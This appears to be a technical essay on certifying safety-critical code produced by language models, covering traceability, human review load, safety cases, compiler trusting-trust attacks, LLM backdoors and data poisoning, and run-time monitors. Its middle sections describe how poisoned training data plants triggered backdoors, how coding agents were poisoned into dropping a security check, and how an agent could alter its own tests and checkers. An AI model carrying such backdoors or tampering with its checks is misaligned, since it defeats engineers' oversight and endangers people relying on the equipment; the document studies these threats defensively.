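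Tools that reconstruct missing links between requirements and code can similarly produce links that look reasonable but are wrong. Researchers usually measure such tools by recall, the share of true links that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its links that are true. For example, if a project has 1,000 true links, a tool that reports 900 of them and 225 false ones has a recall of 90% and a precision of 80%.

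Whether that is good enough depends on how engineers use the links. If they are looking for unrequested functions, a missing link leads only to an unnecessary question, while a false link can hide `smooth_reading()`. If they are assessing a change, missing links are more dangerous because someone may skip a test that needs repeating. A team should measure both kinds of error on a part of its own code where it already knows the correct links.

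### What human review can still carry

People have limited time to decide about every unexplained function, derived requirement and approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

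| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, for every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more substantive reviewing, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

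The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They warn that such short-term measures do not capture defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A fault like the tank's smoothing function could go unnoticed for years if the contents rarely heat at the maximum rate.

The company did not make safety-critical products, gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had an explicit productivity target, so a certifier shouldn't expect the same figures elsewhere. Aviation developers also can't skip the independent checks that DO-178C requires. But they could face the same pressure, and a signature in the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code. An assessor can ask for the reviewers' written questions and findings, and can plant known errors in the code, as they can with specifications.

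Reviewers also increasingly read code with a model's help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This saves time, but reviewers then see the code through another reconstructed explanation. A quarter used AI to decide which changes deserved attention. That use seems safer, as long as people still review everything the standard requires.

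A safety project should first estimate how many hours it has for review, then generate only as much code as its reviewers can handle. Reviewers should spend those hours on the requirements, the assumptions about the equipment, and any functions without a requirement. Static analysis can check that the code follows the coding rules.

### Turning the record into a safety case

A safety case combines the record, the proofs and the tests into an argument. It has a main claim, supporting claims, the evidence for each, and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical form, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the reasoning that links a claim to the claims supporting it, and circles contain references to evidence. Other symbols mark context and assumptions, and a hollow diamond marks a part that still needs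 work.

For the tank, the main claim is that the contents never exceed 95 °C, given the assumed limits on the heating rate, the sensor error and the stored heat. The argument follows the path from the physical limit to the running program:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 keep the contents at or below 95 °C | The heating calculation and measurements on the tank | The owner may fit a more powerful heater |
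| The source code meets R1 and R2 | Proofs, tests and an independent review | The proof of R1 may start from a smoothed reading |
| The machine code behaves as the source does | CompCert's theorem | The theorem does not cover the assembler and linker |
| The program runs fast enough | Timing measurements on the actual processor | The measurements may have missed the slowest path |
| No function lacks a requirement | The backward trace and the removal tests | A false link may hide a function |

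Specialists call such doubts defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a test in which the contents reached 96 °C. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that the test thermometer was out of calibration, removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false. The developers must resolve each doubt or disclose it, so that the certifier can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

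DO-178C doesn't present its reasoning as an explicit assurance case, so *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) aims to uncover the one implicit in it. An explicit argument is especially useful for generated code. If the argument for trusting a review states the assumption that the author understood the requirements, developers can see that they need to replace that assumption when the author is a language model.

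### Language models as authors and reviewers of safety arguments

Real safety cases are much longer than the tank's. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites one for an air traffic control system that could exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to search such a document for the argument, and some end up checking mainly the presentation, which is a good reason to want automated help.

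Software was writing parts of safety cases before language models could. In *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, Basir, Denney and Fischer derived the core structure of the argument from a formal analysis of the code. A language model can also write the parts that no proof covers, but then a person has to check that the evidence supports the claims.

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for evidence that language models do this work well. Only eight of the 14 works they found described a study of effectiveness. Some researchers quizzed the models about notation, although the answers are available in online manuals. Others compared the models' output with human-written examples. In one such study, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about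 the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it fully identified more than half of the defeaters in the original argument.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that these studies do not demonstrate effectiveness. The models may have seen the published examples in training, and the examples were small academic ones that lacked much of what a real certification needs. They also doubt that the tools would save much money, because automation mostly saves typing and the hard part of writing a safety argument is thinking it through. People would have to supervise the models, which is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well they do it.

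Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers of safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, cars and computing, with instructions based on established review criteria. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Newer models would probably do better. However, the study scored reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review could do well on all three and still miss a serious flaw.

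The argument for using models starts from the weaknesses of human authors. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, expects that engineers must justify using AI for now but may one day have to justify not using it. He points out, though, that people sometimes produce a good case because they struggle with it. An engineer who has to explain the 90 °C threshold may notice the missing hot spot, while one who approves a finished explanation may not. Bloomfield admits that he preferred the "worse" safety report himself, so even an expert's preference is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

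Current evidence suggests that it is safer to have a model look for doubts about a safety argument than to have it write the argument. A false doubt about the tank takes up some of an engineer's time, but a persuasive false argument could hide a gap. Finding no doubts should not count as evidence of safety, and a long list of trivial doubts would use up the review hours the project is trying to protect.

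Graydon and Lehman suggest that a simple checklist of common defeaters might help people as much as a language model would. A developer could test this by planting flaws in several safety cases, for example by deleting the limit on the heating rate from the tank's assumptions. Some reviewers would work without aids, some with a checklist and some with a model. The developer could then compare how many planted flaws each group found and how long its reviews took.

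## Checking that tools have not inserted hidden changes

A safety case like the tank's mostly deals with accidental errors. A compiler bug affects programs regardless of their purpose, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of exposing it. Someone who tampers with a compiler can target a single program and keep the change inactive during tests. A certifier therefore also needs evidence that the tools added nothing, and this evidence must hold even if one of the tools is malicious.

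### A change that appears in no source code

Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler can carry a hidden change that appears in no source code. Developers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to build the new one. The old executable can pass on a hidden change to the new compiler even if the new source doesn't contain it.

Thompson's harmless example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab in C. When developers first add it, they must write its numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source. After they install that compiler, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11. Every later compiler then contains the number, although the source no longer does.

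The same trick can preserve an attack:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognizes the Unix login program and makes it accept a second password.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognizes the compiler itself and inserts both additions into it.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

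The source code of both the compiler and the login program is clean, but whenever anyone rebuilds the compiler from its source, the installed compiler puts the hidden changes back into the new one.

A tampered compiler could do the same to the tank by translating the comparison with 90 as a comparison with 97. None of the source review, the proof about the source or the traceability links would reveal the change. Even CompCert has this weakness, because its developers build the executable with an ordinary OCaml compiler, which could insert a change that CompCert's proof doesn't cover.

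### Compiling the compiler twice

Reading a compiler's machine code by hand is impractical. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler developed an alternative from an idea Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The method uses a second compiler that the attacker is unlikely to have altered in the same way.

Let $c_A$ be the executable of the compiler under test and $s_A$ its published source. Let $s_P$ be the source of its "parent", the compiler that supposedly built it, and let $c_T$ be the second compiler. The check has three steps:

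1. Compile $s_P$ with $c_T$. The result is a new copy of the parent.
2. Compile $s_A$ with that new parent.
3. Compare the result with $c_A$, bit for bit.

The compiler passes if

$$\mathrm{compile}\big(s_A,\ \mathrm{compile}(s_P, c_T)\big) = c_A$$

The new parent's file will almost certainly differ from the original parent's, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But both parents come from the same source, so they should behave identically and produce the same output from $s_A$. Similarly, two C compilers translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different instructions, but both versions print 4. If the original parent had inserted something into $c_A$, the new parent's output would not contain it and would differ from $c_A$.

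Wheeler proved with an automated theorem prover that if the files are equal and certain assumptions hold, $c_A$ does what its source specifies. The main assumptions are:

- The second compiler, the computers and the comparison program contain no hidden change that affects this particular build.
- The second compiler gives $s_P$ the intended meaning, including any nonstandard features of the language that it uses.
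- The parent compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

The second compiler can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect this build. A mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, but the cause may not be malicious.

Equal files don't show that the source is harmless or that the compiler translates correctly. Someone still has to read $s_A$ and $s_P$, which is much easier than reading machine code. They also have to check the versions in between, because an attacker could add a self-copying change to one version's source and remove it from the next.

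Wheeler applied the method to four compilers:

| Compiler under test | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | Equal, after Wheeler worked around a bug in tcc and some undefined bytes in its output |
| A small Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Equal |
| The same Lisp compiler with a deliberate hidden change | GNU Clisp | Different, and the extra code referred to a login program |
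| The C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's icc | Equal, after Wheeler fixed build scripts that copied a library instead of rebuilding it |

Both of the larger C compilers failed the check at first for reasons other than tampering, and finding those reasons took a lot of work. A check of Fedora Linux's copy of GCC failed because the Fedora project had not recorded everything needed to rebuild it. A certifier who wants this evidence should therefore ask for a complete build record before the project starts.

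Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail together. Wheeler gives two reasons why this does not undermine the method. First, only one input matters here, the source of the compiler and its parent. Second, two organizations are very unlikely to insert the same elaborate, self-copying change, whereas two programmers can easily make the same mistake. This argument is convincing for GCC and Intel's compiler, but it would be less convincing if one language model had written both compilers, because a single attacker could then have influenced both.

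### Three attacks that left the evidence out of date

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the control logic so that the centrifuges ran under damaging conditions, and it sent normal-looking readings to the operators. It also altered the software that engineers used to read programs back from the controllers, so when they checked what was installed, they saw the original program. Their evidence still described the program they had accepted, but the controllers were running a different one.

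The Triton malware reached safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. They are separate from the normal control system and shut down the plant if the process becomes dangerous. This model was certified under IEC 61508 and had three processors that voted, so a single hardware failure could not disable it. The certification assumed that only authorized engineers would change the program, and voting does not protect against malicious code that all three processors run. The controllers also had a key switch that could block program changes, but staff had reportedly left it in the position that allows them. The attack was discovered after some controllers detected a fault and shut down the plant.

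In 2020, investigators found that attackers had compromised the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a hidden program waited for the compiler to start, then rewrote a source file during the build. SolarWinds signed and shipped the result. The signature correctly showed that the file came from the company and had not changed since signing, but the attackers had already made their change by then. Anyone reviewing the stored source code would not have seen it. The same attack could happen on the server that builds the tank's controller.

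### Connecting the running program to the approved source

Each of the following methods covers part of the path from the source to the controller:

| Method | What a successful check shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build: several parties build the same source and get identical files | No single build machine altered the program | Whether a tool they all used is hostile |
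| Signed build record | Which source, tools and machine the signer reported, and that nobody has changed the record since | Whether the report is true, if an attacker controls the signer |
| Comparison of the installed program with the approved one | The controller held the approved program at the time of the check | Whether the approved program is safe |

To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the compile time or a folder name. Wheeler ran into both problems. An independent rebuild from the stored source would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the rebuilt program would not have matched the one the company shipped.

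Signed build records are easier to introduce. With in-toto, each build step produces a signed list of its input and output files, so a checker can confirm that the right steps ran and nobody altered a file between them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the build process. Its first build level requires a record of how the developers built the program. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing keys away from the build steps. But an attacker who controls the whole build machine could compile an altered file and sign a record that lists the original. A certifier can check a record by having someone else repeat the build it describes.

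To check the installed program, engineers usually compare cryptographic hashes, short values that change if any bit of the program changes. Stuxnet gave them good reason not to read the controller's memory through the workstation that loads its programs. They also shouldn't rely on a hash that the controller calculates itself, because altered software could return the expected value. A separate device that reads the memory directly is better. The comparison must include stored settings, since changing the tank's threshold from 90 to 97 may not require changing the code.

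Malka and colleagues tampered with a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs, and used it to build the Linux distribution NixOS. One altered copy in the initial set of tools was enough to alter every later copy, even though the build made those copies from clean source. In a complete installer, 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that could run from the command line carried a harmless marker, yet none of the functional tests failed. The only program without the marker was Firefox, whose build skips the tool.

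If one of the initial tools used to build NixOS inserted a hidden change, two people who started from the same tools would get identical altered files, so the build would count as reproducible. Diverse double-compiling would also miss the change if it replaced only the compiler and kept that tool. This doesn't contradict Wheeler's theorem, which assumes that the whole environment is free of relevant hidden changes, but few engineers would think to include such a minor tool in that assumption.

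One remedy is to shrink the initial set of tools until people can inspect it. GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, starts from a few hundred bytes of machine code and builds its other tools from readable source. Camlboot does something similar for the OCaml compiler, which could close the gap in CompCert. For a small controller, an independent verifier that compares the finished executable with its input may be more practical, because it can detect a change without identifying the tool that made it.

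### Hidden behavior in models that write code

A language model can also carry a hidden change, known as a backdoor, that alters its behavior only when a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) points out that a backdoor is harder to find than Thompson's change. An expert can in principle find extra instructions in a compiler's machine code, but a model's weights contain no separate piece of code. Reviewers may also dismiss the resulting flaws as ordinary model mistakes.

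Poisoning a language model takes surprisingly little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tested whether poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who can publish web pages could plausibly contribute that much.

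In smaller experiments, poisoned models switched from English to German or complied with harmful requests after a trigger. Phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect, so a tester would have to guess the trigger almost exactly. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. None of these experiments involved writing code, and a backdoor that produces a subtle error in a controller might take more poisoned examples to create than one that produces gibberish.

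Research on code models raises the same concern. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which proposes a defense for models that write hardware designs, cites earlier work in which researchers poisoned code-suggestion models to make them recommend insecure code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies "natural" backdoors, which arise without deliberate poisoning, in models for tasks such as finding defects and repairing code. A project that uses a model to review generated code therefore has to consider backdoors in that model too.

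Reading the training data may not be enough to rule out poisoning. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to love cats generated sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes showed the same preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk depends on how a developer trains the model, and a certifier can ask about the training method.

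Hidden behavior can also exist outside a model's weights. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied coding agents that revise their own instructions and tools after practicing on a set of tasks. They supplied practice tasks that agents could pass only by switching off a security check on web connections. Two of the three systems were vulnerable unmodified, and the third became vulnerable after the researchers changed one of its prompts. In the successful attacks on the two unmodified systems, the agents left out the check in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks, while agents that had practiced on clean tasks never left it out.

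The flaw usually survived further practice on clean tasks and on a general set of security tasks. Practice designed against this flaw helped, but it removed the bad instruction completely in only one of the three systems. Roesner and Kohno added a language model to one system as a security reviewer, and it approved the change in the first round and objected in the second. However, the agents' harmful instructions and tools were readable text, and conventional code analysis would easily have found the missing check in the programs they wrote. A change in a model's weights would leave only the missing check as evidence.

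### Checking source code that a model wrote

Diverse double-compiling and reproducible builds show that an executable matches its source. They cannot detect a hidden change that a language model put into the source, because even an uncompromised compiler will include that change in the executable, and every rebuild will match. Engineers also have no clean source from which to rebuild the model. If its training data was poisoned, retraining it on the same data would probably recreate the backdoor.

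A second model can't serve as Wheeler's second compiler either, because two models asked for the same controller will write different programs, and a bit-for-bit comparison would always fail. Engineers can instead run both programs on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. This test will miss a hidden change if the inputs don't include its trigger, and it may also miss one if poisoned public data reached both models.

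Suppose the tank's generated controller ignores readings of 90 °C or more after one particular sequence of four readings. A sensor that reports 0 to 120 °C in steps of 0.1 °C has 1,201 possible readings, so the number of sequences is

$$1{,}201^4 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{12}$$

A tester who tried a thousand random sequences per second would need about 66 years on average to find the right one.

Other checks would find the change much faster. If the program handles the special sequence in a separate branch, the coverage measurement will show that no test ran it, and a reviewer will ask what it is for. An attacker could avoid this by building the condition into a calculation that runs every time, but an attempt to prove that the heater is off at every reading of 90 °C or more, whatever came before, would still fail. The proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why, as long as a person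 controls the specification.

A proof can't reveal a change that violates no stated requirement. If the program contained a routine that let an outsider load new software over the network, the proof about the heater could still succeed, because it covers the program as written and not any software that replaces it. The engineering record can expose such a routine as a function that no requirement calls for. Static analysis can help find known insecure patterns, like the missing security check.

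These checks are reliable only if the generator can't alter them. Coding agents often run the compiler, the tests and the proof checker, and an agent with write access to these tools could change them as well as the program. The final checks should therefore run on a separate machine, with tools and a specification that the agent has never been able to modify. Engineers should then install the exact file that passed.

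## Protecting the system with a run-time monitor

The methods so far try to establish, before installation, that a controller will behave safely. Engineers can instead assume that it might not, and place a small verified program, called a run-time monitor, between the controller and the equipment. The monitor checks the running system and overrides the controller when a limit is near. The override doesn't depend on why a command is dangerous, so it can stop the effects of a hidden trigger as well as those of an ordinary bug. The certifier then has to verify the monitor and whatever takes over from the controller, both of which can be much simpler than the controller.

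### How the Simplex architecture works

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed to let engineers test new controllers and install updates on running safety-critical systems. Sha, one of its inventors, explains the idea with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person does the rearranging instead of the fast program.

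A command to a machine is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to ask only whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe afterward. One cycle works like this:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or generated code, proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out which states the system could reach before the backup could take effect.
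3. If the backup could keep the system safe from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.
5. Once the system is well away from the limit, the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

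To state the switching condition formally, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. This set is smaller than the set of states where nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one meter from a wall at 10 m/s has not crashed, but no backup can save it. Let $\tau$ be the longest time until the backup could take effect, and $\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(x)$ the set of all states the system could reach from state $x$ in that time, whatever the complex controller does. The complex controller may stay in charge only if

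$$\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

If the system starts in $\mathcal{R}$ and passes this check, it will still be in $\mathcal{R}$ when the next check can take effect. It then either passes again or switches to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe. This argument depends only on $\tau$, $\mathcal{R}$ and the prediction being right, not on how the complex controller works.

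The backup also determines how much freedom the complex controller has. If engineers can prove the backup safe from only a few states, the monitor has to intervene early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving a mobile robot several backups and working out during operation which regions are safe for each.

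### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and the backup applies the brakes fully, slowing it by 5 m/s every second. A total delay of 0.3 seconds covers the wait for the monitor's next check, the calculation and the response of the brakes. If the speed stays constant during the delay, the vehicle needs this distance to stop:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = (10 \times 0.3) + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 3 + 10 = 13\ \text{m}$$

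The monitor must therefore act before the obstacle is nearer than 13 m. If it acts at exactly 13 m, the brakes take hold 10 m from the obstacle and the vehicle just stops in time. If the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed, perhaps because the road is wet, it doesn't:

| Actual braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle if the monitor acts at 13 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 13 m | 0 m/s |
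| 4 m/s² | 15.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 23 m | 7.1 m/s |

With half the assumed braking, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 70% of its original speed, even though the monitor met its specification.

Constant speed during the delay is also an assumption about the complex controller, the one untrusted component. If that controller can accelerate the vehicle at 2 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels 3.09 m, reaches 10.6 m/s and needs another 11.24 m to stop. The monitor then has to act at 14.3 m.

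### Limiting commands gradually

A simple switch does nothing at 13.1 m and brakes fully at 12.9 m. A monitor that uses a control barrier function instead restricts the controller continuously more as the system approaches the limit.

Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is zero at the edge of the recoverable states and positive inside it. The monitor allows a command $u$ only if $h$ does not fall too fast:

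$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

For the vehicle, leaving out the delay at first, $h$ can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$. If $u$ is the vehicle's acceleration, then $\dot h = -v - vu/b$, and the condition becomes

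$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 10 m/s, with $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance to the obstacle | Distance left after an emergency stop ($h$) | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | Hold its speed |
| 15 m | 5 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

Full braking satisfies the condition whenever $h$ is not negative, so the monitor can always allow at least one command. Engineers can account for the delay by applying the rule to the vehicle's predicted position 0.3 seconds later. At a constant 10 m/s, this adds 3 m to each distance in the first column.

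Finding a suitable $h$ is much harder for an aircraft, whose controls have hard limits and whose motion involves many variables. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the problem by simulating the backup maneuver during flight. Let $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ be the state after $\theta$ seconds of that maneuver. Let $h$ now measure only the distance to the operating limits, and let $h_b$ be non-negative in a small set of states where the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely, such as level flight. The monitor then calculates

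$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}$$

If $h_I$ is not negative, the maneuver stays within the limits for $T$ seconds and ends in the small set. For the vehicle, this means simulating two seconds of full braking and checking that the vehicle stops before the obstacle. The system, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. The pilot's command passes unchanged far from a limit, and the backup's share rises to 100% as $h_I$ approaches zero.

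### Aviation's standard practice

ASTM International, a standards organization, adapted the Simplex idea for aircraft in its standard F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM calls the approach run-time assurance. Its trusted components are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions.

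The standard distinguishes the limit that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the vehicle, the limit is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is 13 m. The system can cross the threshold in normal operation, and the recovery function then either brings it back or holds it safely between the threshold and the limit. If the system crosses the limit, run-time assurance has failed. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, because those delays determine how far apart the threshold and the limit must be.

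Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of operating conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehavior, and $D_{RF}$ the set in which a recovery function can keep the system safe, the protected region is their overlap:

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M$$

The system may rely on run-time assurance only inside this region. Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor has a range of 20 m. At 15 m/s, the vehicle needs 27 m to stop, so the monitor would detect an obstacle too late. Solving $0.3v + v^2/10 = 20$ gives a maximum speed of about 12.7 m/s. Something other than the complex controller has to enforce this limit.

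The trusted components must be as reliable as the function they guard would have to be without them. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the revision of that standard, gives the example of a function that would need Level A assurance. Its monitor, switch and recovery function then need Level A too. Assuring them takes less work because they are small, but the standard of evidence is no lower.

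Opinions differ on how much evidence the complex controller still needs. ASTM says that run-time assurance can be an alternative to conventional design evidence, but warns against using it to make up for a poor design. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), which gives NASA's preliminary recommendations, says that run-time assurance does not remove any obligation to assure the monitored system. The stricter view seems right unless engineers can show that the monitor covers every way the controller could cause harm. For example, a monitor that only prevents collisions would not stop a vehicle's controller from locking the doors during a fire.

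Hazard analysis identifies the ways a system can become unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies it to a neural-network autopilot for formation flight, to identify the constraints a monitor should enforce to avoid collisions and stay inside a permitted area.

### Evidence from trials

The best-known system of this kind in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s. It lets the human pilot fly until a crash is imminent, then takes control, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. The pilot is treated as the "complex function" because pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

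Guardrails was also flight-tested on an F-16, the X-62 VISTA, which the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controls. In 14 tests over five flights, it enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and horizontal position, separately and in combination. Some pilots tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

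Humans flew these tests, but the design is also meant for AI controllers. A pilot trying to break a limit is a demanding test, but a neural network could fail in ways a pilot would not, such as reversing its commands many times a second. There were also few tests. Even if they had been a random sample of flying conditions, a failure rate of up to about 19% per test would still be plausible after 14 successes in a row. The case for Guardrails therefore depends mostly on its mathematics and the accuracy of its aircraft model.

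*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a neural network and had it fly the same aircraft, VISTA, autonomously within six months. This is evidence that learned controllers can be put on real aircraft quickly, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would catch their mistakes.

Evidence for the combination comes mainly from smaller systems and simulations. Jäger and colleagues guarded a robot's path-following controller that had learned by imitating examples. They report that the system stayed safe both with this controller and when they deliberately introduced faults. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned controller with a conventional one and limits how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. The combined controller gave the best overall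 balance of results on a model of an F-18 recovering from dangerous attitudes, but limits on the control surfaces alone do not prevent an aircraft from hitting the ground.

If a controller rarely misbehaves, the monitor rarely has to intervene, so a successful trial may show only that the controller was good. Cofer (2023) describes work on neural-network collision avoidance at the aerospace company Collins that includes an intentionally defective network. A certifier could ask for a test with a deliberately defective controller, using faults that push the system toward each limit at the highest speed and with the longest delay.

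### How the protection fails

Some systems have no backup that is safe in every situation. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead of the vehicle, the vehicle is already outside the recoverable set and the monitor can only reduce the speed of impact. Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, and an airplane can't stop in midair. The heated tank is an unusually easy case because the heater can always be turned off. In a German study of cargo drones that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the backup ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down before it reaches a populated area. The designers could accept the loss of the drone because it carried nobody and flew over empty land.

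A sensor error can be as dangerous as weak brakes. If the distance sensor reads 3 m too high, the monitor acts when the obstacle is only 10 m away, the brakes take hold at 7 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s. One purpose of the input manager in ASTM's design is to catch sensor errors by comparing measurements. At 10 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by 1 m every 0.1 seconds, so a reading that stays the same while the wheels turn must be wrong. This check would not detect a constant error of 3 m, because the readings would still fall at the right rate, but a second sensor of a different type might reveal it.

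Engineers could allow for all this by making the monitor act earlier, but then it would intervene when nothing is wrong. If they assume braking of only 2.5 m/s², the monitor acts at 23 m. A competent controller that brakes at 3 m/s² to stop 1 m short of the obstacle would start braking at 17.7 m, so the monitor would override it every time. A monitor set for 5 m/s² would never interfere with this stop. Frequent emergency braking can cause accidents and gives the owner a reason to switch the monitor off. Near the threshold, the system may switch back and forth between the two controllers. Designers can prevent this by returning control only after the vehicle is some distance from the threshold.

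The monitor also has to keep running when the complex controller fails. Sha lists three conditions: the complex software can't corrupt the backup, the backup always runs on time, and it keeps working despite every fault the designers planned for. If both programs share a processor and the neural network uses too much of its time, every 0.1 seconds of extra delay at 10 m/s adds a meter to the vehicle's stopping distance. Sha suggests generating the backup's circuit directly on a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. Brat and Pai recommend more generally that conditions that disable the controller should not also disable the monitor.

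Separate hardware doesn't help if both programs contain the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learned components can share design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main common-cause concern in the nuclear industry is software faults shared by identical copies. A monitor written by the same language model as the controller is not an identical copy, but experiments with separately generated programs found many shared failures. Suppose the model leaves the 0.3-second delay out of both programs. The controller brakes too late, and the monitor doesn't act until 10 m, so the impact is again at 5.5 m/s.

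A person should derive the monitor's limits from physical measurements. Software can still generate the monitor's code, because the specification is usually short and a separate tool can check the code against it.
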